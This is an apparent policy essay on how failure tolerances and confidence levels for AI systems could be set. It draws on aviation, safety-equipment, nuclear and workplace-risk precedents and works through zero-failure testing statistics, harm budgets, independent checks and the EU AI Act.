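The strictest figure, aviation's one in a billion, is the one that owes least to testing the finished product.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. The appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's current guidance, explains how British officials derived it. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of these accidents. They wanted the new design to do no worse, so they allowed severe accidents from system faults at most once per ten million flight hours.

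But as *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance document, points out, nobody can say whether a design meets a total like that until they have analysed all its systems. So the officials assumed that there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Only the first of these three numbers comes from the accident record. The second was a rough estimate, and the training firm Sassofia (2024), restating the European guidance, describes the third as arbitrary.

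The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore applies to a single *failure condition*, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to crashes in general. If all the aircraft of one type fly 60 million hours in total, a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, but 100 such conditions would cause about six accidents on average. An AI developer who adopted 10⁻⁹ per hour as the limit for all catastrophic failures together would be a hundred times stricter than Concorde's certifiers.

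A catastrophic failure is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA allows higher rates for less severe failures. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, 10⁻⁵ for those that might cause lesser injuries or greatly increase the crew's workload, and 10⁻³ for minor ones.

Testing can't demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so engineers calculate it by multiplying the probabilities of more frequent failures. Suppose a pump fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and its backup has already failed unnoticed on one flight in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft loses both pumps at a rate of 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Service records can support the figure for each pump but can't show that the failures are independent, so the FAA recommends separate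 studies of anything that could disable both pumps, such as a fire, a burst tyre or the same maintenance mistake.

The FAA also generally considers a probability calculation insufficient by itself. With rare exceptions, it won't accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. For software too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers can rely on *development assurance*, which means writing down every requirement and verifying that the design meets it, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This reduces mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often the software fails.

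Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers who don't measure a program's failure rate can end up improving the wrong part of a system. In his example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part can cause an accident on its own. The mechanical part's failure rate is 10⁻² and the third part's is 10⁻⁵. If engineers give the program an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, they will work on improving the third part. If they can justify only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the third part, and they should improve the pair first.

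### Safety equipment and nuclear reactors

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). According to a reference sheet from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 1 equipment that has to act no more than once a year is allowed a probability of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of failing each time it is needed. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Equipment that acts more often has limits on its probability of failure per hour instead.

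To choose a level, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains, the operator needs to know how often the equipment must act and how often an accident would be tolerable. Suppose the pressure gets too high once in five years and the operator would tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The equipment may then fail on at most

0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005

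of demands, which falls within SIL 3. The standard therefore turns a tolerable accident rate into a tolerable failure rate, but the operator has to bring the accident rate. IEC (2010) says that even the method for choosing a level depends on the industry and the circumstances.

Nuclear regulators took decades to adopt numerical safety goals. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission's predecessor told Congress in 1956 that designers should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". Nobody had enough experience with reactors to estimate that probability, so engineers assumed that severe accidents could happen and relied on containment and isolation to protect the public.

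The British nuclear official F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical safety criterion in 1967. In 1973, US regulatory staff suggested a limit of one serious accident per million reactor-years, although there was no method for calculating the risk of the most common type of reactor until 1975. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work on formal safety goals only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and adopted them in 1986.

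Under the safety goals of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the average nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. If 5 people in 10,000 die in other accidents each year, the limit is 5 in 10 million per year. A second goal applies the same percentage to cancer deaths. The NRC notes that the policy was not a regulation, though it influenced many regulatory decisions.

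Engineers usually work with a more technical measure, the frequency of damage to the reactor core. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) gives the US limit as one in 10,000 reactor-years and the French limit as one in 100,000. Engineers calculate each plant's frequency, and the estimates can be unstable. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a critic of the industry's risk assessments, describes two plants in Tennessee with the same design and operator. The newer plant was first estimated to be 13 times more likely to have an accident than the older one, but only twice as likely after recalculation.

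Nuclear engineers also use a criterion known as 95/95. They simulate an accident, such as a burst cooling pipe, and must show with 95% confidence that the fuel has at least a 95% chance of staying within a safety limit. By the zero-failure formula, 59 simulations with randomly drawn conditions are enough if all of them stay within the limit. The 5% tolerance applies only after the pipe has burst, so the overall failure rate is much lower. If a pipe bursts once in 10,000 reactor-years, the fuel exceeds the limit at most once in 200,000 reactor-years. An AI developer therefore can't use 95/95 as a precedent for ordinary requests, which don't depend on a rare accident happening first.

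### Standards without a fixed rate

Makers of medical devices test the finished product. ISO 13485, the industry's quality standard, calls for them to justify their sample sizes but sets no failure rate, so manufacturers commonly tie the rate to the possible harm. For a fault that could injure a patient, a manufacturer might require 95% confidence that at least 99% of units are free of it, which takes 299 units without a failure. For a fault that is merely annoying, it might require the same confidence that at least 90% are free of it, which takes 29. These tolerances are much looser than aviation's, though a rate per unit isn't directly comparable with a rate per hour. They are roughly what a manufacturer can practically demonstrate by testing physical units.

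Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no number either. It requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles would be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This benchmark is stricter than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or tired, but nobody keeps separate accident statistics for careful and competent drivers. A self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it matches the average American driver. If careful drivers had half the average rate of fatal accidents, it would need 550 million miles to show that it matches them.

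### What makes a rate acceptable?

Most of these numbers began as comparisons with existing risks. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 2001, puts the limit of tolerable risk at one death a year per 1,000 workers, and one per 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE first chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk that high-risk groups already faced.

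HSE's limit for large accidents has a similar origin. HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if the estimated frequency at a single industrial site is above one in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risks there to be just tolerable after improvements and a discussion in Parliament.

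One objection to basing limits on existing risks is that those risks may themselves be too high. In 1999/2000 about one British construction worker in 21,000 died at work, and HSE's limit for workers allowed about twenty times that risk, even though construction is a dangerous industry. HSE replies that the limits rarely decide a case because they were meant for the activities that are hardest to control. This is a fair defence of using the limit as a maximum, though it would be a poor target.

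The engineer Chauncey Starr compared the size of existing risks with the benefits people received in return. In a 1969 article he used accident statistics and economic data to infer which trade-offs society had accepted, an approach now known as *revealed preference*. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times higher when they choose the activity, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes the risk on them. But people may not know the risks they run, and a miner's decision to go to work shows little about the risks he finds acceptable if his town has only one employer. Starr's method does have the advantage that real choices, unlike survey answers, have consequences for the people who make them. HSE's limits reflect a similar distinction between chosen and imposed risks, but differ by a factor of only ten.

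The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked people directly, which is the *expressed preference* approach. In their 1978 study, Oregon residents rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and considered many of the current risks too high. This counts against reading the status quo as consent. The usual objection to this approach is that people's answers vary with the wording of the question and with how frightening a hazard sounds. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* confirms that people typically fear some causes of death considerably more than others.

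However, the public can have good reason to object strongly to a hazard even when the average risk is low. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and their often young tenants bore the risk.

*Cost-benefit analysis* compares the benefit of a further reduction in risk with its cost. In 1980 an advisory committee to the NRC proposed that reactor operators should spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to avert an early death. It also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people at once would count as nearly 4,000 deaths. Under such a rule, a safeguard that cost $20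 million and prevented a tenth of a death on average would not be worth buying. HSE objects that a pure cost-benefit rule sets no upper limit on risk, so a few people could face a very high risk of death as long as everyone else gained enough. The simplest way to meet this objection is to combine the rule with an upper limit on risk.

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports criticism that the principle is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The principle is vague, but this allows a regulator to apply it before anyone knows what failure rate an industry can achieve. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also limits the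 burden on operators whose risks are already very low. Under its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, these operators can generally rely on following up-to-date codes and good practice.

HSE combines several of these grounds. It treats risks above the upper limits as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Between those limits and one death in a million a year, employers have to weigh costs against benefits, giving extra weight to safety. Good practice applies throughout. This is better than relying on any one ground, because the limit protects individuals from high risks that the benefits might otherwise justify, and weighing costs keeps employers from treating the limit as a target. The framework has also lasted, and HSE (2025) says it does not intend to change the principles as it moves them to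 new web pages.

### Do the precedents transfer to AI?

At the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute brought together people from AI companies, aviation and nuclear power to discuss risk thresholds for AI. Their account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describes two main difficulties. The most advanced AI systems are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes their risks hard to estimate. Some participants replied that nuclear power was new too when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

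The reply is right about setting numbers. US regulatory staff proposed one in a million before anyone could calculate whether a reactor met it, and in 1979 the NRC's advisers argued that even uncertain goals would give engineers a useful yardstick. But making such a number usable can take a long time. For its first decades the nuclear industry relied on thick containment buildings and distance from cities, and a model that anyone can reach over the internet has neither of these protections.

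Aviation regulators also apply old failure-rate limits to new machines. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that Europe's regulator plans to apply the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. Engineers can list the ways an air taxi's motors, batteries and controllers can fail and estimate how often each failure will happen. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, because its billions of parameters don't have separate failure rates to combine, and we don't know all the ways it can fail.

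Another difference is that an AI model may face attackers who search for its weak points. The FAA intends its probabilities only for hazards that are "statistically controllable", which such attackers are not. The NRC's advisers gave sabotage as one reason nobody could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than one per 10,000 reactor-years.

Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. This is a serious problem for catastrophic harms such as help with a biological weapon, where the estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions about what people would do, but much less so for failures that testers can count.

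For countable failures, one advantage AI developers have over the older fields is that they can run many copies of a system at once. A thousand copies of the dose assistant could produce about 300,000 answers in under an hour. If none were failures, that would support a failure rate of at most one in 100,000, the strict end of SIL 4, at 95% confidence. The operator of an emergency valve that acts once a year could never collect such a record from use. Ashmore shows that small conventional programs can already be tested on this scale. His automated setup ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core machine could run 4.61 million tests in under eight minutes, enough to support a failure rate of at most one in a million at 99% confidence if there were no failures.

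Checking the results is the slow part of Ashmore's program, as it is with the dose assistant. Without the checker, the program would have run about 3,000 times faster.

AI companies can also log every request with its answer and rerun the failed ones on the next version, whereas air accident investigators often have to reconstruct a failure from wreckage and a flight recorder. Few older industries have had records as complete as these logs, although the logs don't record what happened afterwards, for example to a patient.

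It therefore makes sense to borrow different standards from these fields for different harms. For frequent failures of limited severity, the rates used for safety equipment and medical devices can be tested directly, and AI developers can be asked for better evidence than a valve maker could give. For catastrophic failures, aviation's ban on single points of failure is more useful than its one-in-a-billion limit on failure rates. If an AI system controls the floodgates of a dam, the operator shouldn't rely on the model alone to prevent a flood, whatever its test record. Suppose the model gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 decisions and a separate mechanical limiter fails to block one such command in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in ten million decisions, and engineers can test both parts. A second language model would be a weaker safeguard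 than the limiter, since it may make the same mistakes as the first.

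## How could a tolerance and a confidence level be derived for an AI policy?

One way to derive a tolerance is to decide how much harm is acceptable and divide it by the number of demands. The confidence level then depends on the consequences of accepting a bad system and of refusing a good one. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to justify the numbers and to find a feasible test.

### From a harm budget to a tolerance

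The first step is to specify the failure and its severity. "Wrong answer" is too broad for the dose assistant, because it covers both a dose that is 5% too low and one that is ten times too high. Suppose the failure is a recommended dose high enough to put the patient in hospital. Milder errors would have a separate, higher tolerance.

Next, the developer counts the demands, say a million questions a day. The responsible authority then sets a harm budget, for example one serious failure per 100 days. Dividing the budget by the number of demands gives the tolerance:

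ε = 1 / (1,000,000 × 100) = 10⁻⁸.

Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 300 million answers without a serious failure. Parallel copies of the assistant could produce them in weeks, but a pharmacist checking one answer a minute would need about 2,800 working years.

The budget is also only an average, so even an assistant that exactly meets the tolerance has a 26% chance of two or more serious failures in any 100 days. An authority that wants the budget to be a maximum has to choose a stricter tolerance.

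The tolerance can be looser if the budget counts injured patients instead of wrong answers. If only one patient in 20 would follow a dangerous answer without anyone noticing, a budget of one injury per 100 days allows a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which takes about 15 million clean tests to demonstrate. This calculation also requires evidence for the one-in-20 figure.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar calculation for harms that depend on what other people do. It defines a risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. Developers would then translate the tolerance into a threshold for what the model can do and a matching threshold for how well the safeguards must work. One example tolerance in the paper is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

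Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year to get such help, and that one unblocked attempt in 100 would lead to damage. A 10% annual chance corresponds to about 0.1 damaging attacks a year, so the safeguards may let through

0.1 / (1,000 × 0.01) = 1%

of attempts. If a better model raised the attackers' success rate to one in ten, the safeguards could let through only 0.1%.

The number of attempts and their success rate are hard to estimate. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks and applies the idea to phishing. These networks break the path to harm into linked variables and update their probabilities as evidence arrives. A network makes each assumption visible, but one poor estimate can make its result unreliable.

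### When the test is too large

If nobody can run the test, the developer can restrict the product's use. Suppose only hospital pharmacists may use the assistant, and they ask 10,000 questions a day. The same budget then gives a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and requires about 3 million clean tests. The restriction limits the total number of failures but doesn't make any single answer safer. If 100 such products each had a separate budget, together they could produce a serious failure every day. The authority therefore has to set one budget for all similar products together.

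Another way out is an independent check. Suppose a simple program blocks any dose outside the permitted range for the drug and patient. If it misses at most one serious error in 1,000, the assistant may make one in 100,000 answers, since 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸. The developer can support the assistant's figure with about 300,000 clean answers, and the program's figure by showing that it blocks about 3,000 serious errors out of 3,000. (Each of these claims has 95% confidence. To be 95% confident in both at once, the developer needs about 23% more tests of each kind.)

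The 3,000 errors have to resemble the ones the assistant makes. Collecting that many real errors would take about 300 million questions, the number the developer was trying to avoid, so testers have to invent them. Invented errors are easier to defend for doses, where a program only has to compare numbers, than for most things a language model writes.

British regulators relied on a backup system when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the main protection system, which relied on software, was originally required to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could make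 a stronger reliability claim for the backup, which was simpler and built from hardware. Tests after the licensing supported the one in 1,000 figure.

A developer can also release the assistant in stages. After 300,000 live questions without a serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the assistant meets a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. At that failure rate, the budget of one serious failure per 100 days allows only 1,000 questions a day. Doubling the number of questions answered without a serious failure allows the daily traffic to double, so a developer who expanded as fast as the record allowed would double the traffic about every 208 days. Growing from 1,000 questions a day to a million would take nearly six years.

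Few companies would wait that long. The early stages can go faster if a pharmacist reviews each answer before the patient sees it, because failures then do no harm. Reviewing 300,000 answers at one a minute would take one pharmacist almost three years, or a team of ten a few months. For the dose assistant, the most practical plan is probably to combine this review with the independent check.

### One test result, many claims

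A test without failures doesn't produce a single bound. After n clean tests, the upper bound on the failure probability is about ln(1/δ)/n, so it depends on the confidence level. For 2,995 clean tests:

| Confidence | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.023% |
| 80% | 0.054% |
| 95% | 0.10% |
| 99% | 0.15% |
| 99.9% | 0.23% |
| 99.9999% | 0.46% |

All six statements are correct, and a developer could advertise the most flattering one. But an assistant that fails on 0.023% of questions passes this test half the time, so the claim at 50% confidence is very weak. The authority should set the tolerance and the confidence level before the test.

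Raising the confidence level also takes relatively few extra tests. Going from 95% to 99.9999% takes 4.6 times as many tests, the same increase as making the tolerance 4.6 times stricter. When a failure could kill someone, there is little reason to keep the customary 95%.

### Choosing the confidence from the costs of error

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how much confidence to require is a value judgment. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he compares two claims: that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He says we should demand more confidence about the drug because a mistake would be worse. He also quotes a statistics textbook on the usual significance levels of 5%, 1% and 0.3%, which had become customary without strict theoretical justification.

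Some of Rudner's opponents replied that scientists can report the strength of the evidence and let others decide whether it is enough. Rudner answered that reporting the strength of the evidence already means accepting a hypothesis about how strong it is. This answer is weak for a clean test, since the tester can publish the whole table above and leave the choice to the authority. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with the critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. In practice, a certificate needs a pass mark, and whoever sets it decides which mistakes to risk.

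A simple model shows how the costs can determine the confidence. Suppose that a new dose assistant is equally likely to be good, with a failure probability of 0.01%, or bad, with one of 0.1%. Accepting a bad assistant costs k times as much as refusing a good one, and testing costs nothing. A zero-failure test of n questions then has an expected cost of

½ · [k · e^(−0.001n) + 1 − e^(−0.0001n)].

This is lowest when n = ln(10k) / 0.0009:

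| Cost of accepting a bad assistant, relative to refusing a good one | Clean tests | Confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1% | Chance of refusing a good assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,558 | 92.3% | 23% |
| 10 | 5,117 | 99.4% | 40% |
| 100 | 7,675 | 99.95% | 54% |

The last column is the producer's risk, and in the third row the test rejects more than half of the good assistants. A longer test, with about 14,000 questions and three permitted failures, keeps the confidence at 99.95% but rejects only about 5% of good assistants.

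The producer's risk is also a risk to patients, because rejecting a good assistant leaves them with whatever they had before. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) roughly estimates from studies of hospital drug charts that 1% to 2% of administrations involve a dose error. Suppose a hospital gives 1,000 doses a day with an error rate of 1%, and an assistant would cut that to 0.1%. Each day of delay would then allow nine avoidable errors, and a test that takes an extra 100 days would allow 900. Insisting on a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ in this hospital would harm patients. A strict tolerance is easier to justify where people would otherwise have asked a pharmacist, so the harm budget should account for what users would do without the product.

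### When a small doubt outweighs the tolerance

For very severe failures, even 95% confidence may be far too low. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 1 − x confident that a system's failure probability is at most y, and who has no other beliefs about it. In the worst case, if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as

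x + y − xy.

With x = 5% and y = 10⁻⁹, this is 5%, and the one-in-a-billion tolerance makes almost no difference. To keep the probability below one in 1,000 without any testing, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a claim of one in 10,000.

Clean tests make this much less pessimistic, because a system that always fails would fail the first test. If the same expert then sees a million clean tests, the worst case falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is still 20 times the tolerance. It takes about 19 million clean tests for the doubt to contribute as little to the worst case as the tolerance does.

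The 5% chance that the failure rate exceeds 10⁻⁹ adds little risk if it comes only from luck in sampling. After 3 billion clean tests, a Bayesian with a uniform prior puts the average failure probability at about 0.3 in a billion, because a rate above 10⁻⁹ would probably be only slightly above it. The possibility that the test itself was flawed is more dangerous, for example because the checker had the same blind spot as the assistant.

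Ord and colleagues give a formula for this kind of doubt. If X is a catastrophe and A is the event that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A).

"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) gives the example of a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw, because the paper cites a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

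For the dose assistant, suppose there is a 1% chance that the checker shares a blind spot, and that serious failures would then occur on one question in 100,000. This adds 10⁻⁷ to the failure probability, which is ten times the tolerance. Asking more questions with the same checker wouldn't reduce this addition, but using a second checker built in a different way would. If the second checker also had a 1% chance of missing the fault, independently of the first, the addition would fall to 10⁻⁹.

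More severe failures require more confidence because their tolerance ε is stricter, which makes the same amount of doubt larger relative to it. As a rule of thumb, the probability that the safety argument is wrong, multiplied by the probability of failure if it is wrong, should be well below ε. Safety standards rarely address this. Bishop and colleagues point out that IEC 61508 sets failure rates but doesn't specify how confident anyone must be that a system meets them. A British nuclear study group discussed adding a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable" to the duty to reduce risks, but nobody had adopted the idea by 2011.

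Testing supports a stronger claim if the assessor believes that the system may have no faults. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.05%. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case failure probability is still about 0.05%, but it falls to 0.019% if the expert also gave the system a 50% chance of having no faults. Such a belief may be reasonable for a short program that compares doses with a table, but not for a language model.

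### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed a way to keep these choices separate from the testing. In Stage One, a public authority fixes the tolerance and the input domain, such as the amount of camera noise or rewording that the system must handle. In Stage Two, the developer tests the system against both. The system receives a certificate only if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the tolerance.

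The proposal compares the tolerance to a speed limit, which implicitly accepts the accidents that still happen below it. The tolerance and confidence level are both public, so anyone with access to the system can repeat the test, and a material update to the system requires a new test. The best part of the proposal is that an authority chooses the tolerance, so the developer can't choose a convenient one after seeing the results. Whether the authority has a legitimate claim to make that choice is a separate question.

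For Stage Two, Levy and Perl use two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) estimates how often random disturbances make an image classifier go wrong. Levy and Katz consider these errors too rare to count directly, so their method also uses near misses. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes, say, 1,000 randomly disturbed copies. For each copy, the tester records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong label.

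If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation give the chance of a score above the failure threshold. In one example, the mean is 0.499, the standard deviation 0.059 and the threshold 0.6. The threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so about 4% of disturbed images would fail.

The scores often aren't normally distributed. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images initially gave normal scores. RoMA then applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution more normal, and tests them again. If they still fail, it gives no result. RoMA gave a result for 82% of the images in one experiment and 90% in another.

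Passing a normality test only weakly supports a claim about very rare failures. A normally distributed value has a probability of about 10⁻⁹ of falling more than six standard deviations above the mean, but a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything beyond about three and a half, so the claim depends on a part of the distribution that nobody has observed. Even if the distribution is exactly normal, underestimating the standard deviation by a tenth makes the estimated failure rate too low by a factor of roughly 25 to 50.

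RoMA covers only variations on one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to a whole category, such as aeroplanes. It draws images from the category, runs RoMA on each, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. With 100 images per category, the robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. But the chosen error margin was 5%, which is 50 million times a tolerance of 10⁻⁹. The average also leaves out images that the network misclassified before they were disturbed, and this network misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test images.

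As evidence of RoMA's accuracy, Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact calculation in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025). The two methods agreed to within one percentage point on six small networks. These networks failed on between 11% and 95% of inputs, so an error of one percentage point is negligible for them, but it is ten million times a tolerance of 10⁻⁹.

The same paper applies RoMA to two versions of a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation, but the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of a full count.

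When the scores aren't normal, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the input domain until they are, or testing every possible input, which is rarely feasible. They would require the certificate to state which regions it excludes. That is honest, but users will still make typing errors even if the certificate doesn't cover them. RoMA also needs a runner-up label to score, and the dose assistant has none because it writes free text.

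### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with a camera system that brakes a car when it sees a pedestrian. They borrow aviation's tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

Σ ωᵢ · P(failure in condition i) ≤ tolerance,

where ωᵢ is how often the car meets condition i. Suppose glare is present 10% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always, and each gets a third of the budget. The failure rate may then be at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ in glare, 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ with a scratched lens and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ from noise. This *risk budget* is a useful tool, because it tells engineers which condition to work on and lets them tolerate more failures in rare conditions.

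The test is the problem. Levy and Perl write that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size for 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. It is

ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure test needs 4.6 billion images, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. But those images would have to be independent, and disturbed copies of a few thousand photographs are not independent.

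Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and may force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. An authority that adopted the framework should keep Stage One and replace Hoeffding's bound with an exact bound wherever testers can count failures.

The units don't match either, because the tolerance is a rate per hour and the test measures a rate per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If each image failed independently with a probability of 10⁻⁹ and every failure mattered, the rate would be about one per 10,000 hours, over 100,000 times the tolerance. One missed image rarely matters, because the next arrives a thirtieth of a second later, but failures may not be independent, and a pedestrian in dark clothes may be missed in every image.

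It is better to define a demand as one occasion on which the car has to brake. If that happens once in 100 hours, a tolerance of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per occasion. Showing this with 99% confidence takes about 46 million tests without a failure. A simulator could run that many, but someone would have to show that it is realistic. Braking for no reason can also cause a crash, so it needs a separate limit.

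Levy and Perl call the case a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate. They say full validation would require a real deployed system and an independently chosen threshold.

### Setting limits with stakeholders

The method of Albertini and colleagues, *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, is for more modest claims. A company first agrees with its stakeholders on a minimum performance. Testers then draw a sample that represents the different kinds of input in realistic proportions. To see how much the result might vary, they use *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples of the same size from the original one, with replacement, 1,000 times. Finally, they calculate a capability index:

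(average performance − limit) / (average performance − lower end of the 95% interval).

An index above 1 means that the whole interval is above the limit.

The system that estimates free deck space on oil platforms was right on 35 of 42 images, or 83%, against a limit of 70%. The bootstrap interval ran from 71.4% to 92.9%, so the index was 1.12. The interval and index show how narrow the margin is, which the 83% alone does not. Albertini and colleagues concluded that the company could consider deploying the system but should keep monitoring it.

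The margin may be even narrower. An exact binomial interval has a lower bound of about 68.6%, which gives an index of about 0.9, and that score is unacceptable under the method. Forty-two images are too few to decide firmly either way.

Bootstrapping also can't measure uncertainty when the sample contains no failures. If the system had been right on all 42 images, every resample would have been perfect. Calculating the index would have required dividing by zero, and the interval would have had no width, even though the exact 95% bound would still have allowed a failure rate of about 7%. The method therefore suits failures that are common and do little harm, such as a bad estimate of deck space, but can't support the tolerances that serious harm requires.

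The method's most useful feature is the conversation at the start. Albertini and colleagues interviewed four AI practitioners, who all said they would adopt the method. This is weak evidence, because two of the four worked on the systems in the study and the researchers presented the method before asking. The practitioners also reasonably objected that stakeholders may be unable to name a limit when the problem is too abstract.

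Stakeholders can also leave out a limit on one kind of error. The credit card company required its model to catch at least 98% of frauds, and the model caught 99.1%. But it also flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions along with 8,951 fraudulent ones, so more than half of its alarms were false. The method allows an upper limit on false alarms, which customers with legitimate payments might have wanted, but the company's requirement didn't include one.

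## Who sets the numbers now, and who should?

Today, the developer usually decides how often an AI system may fail. The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring a stated limit, but it lets the company that sells the system choose the number.

### What the law requires

Article 9 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must reduce the risk from each hazard, and from all of them together, until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", as quoted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Article 15 requires the provider to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use. A provider that follows both articles will have set something like a tolerance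 before testing, which is good practice, but neither article gives a value for it or mentions a confidence level.

Technical standards could supply the numbers, as the FAA's guidance does for each severity of aircraft failure. The draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It gives providers a procedure for setting separate criteria for each remaining risk and for the total. Legislators had left the number to a standards committee, which has now left it to providers. The committee could have proposed rates by severity of harm, though it had reason not to set a single failure rate, since none could suit both recruitment software and a medical device.

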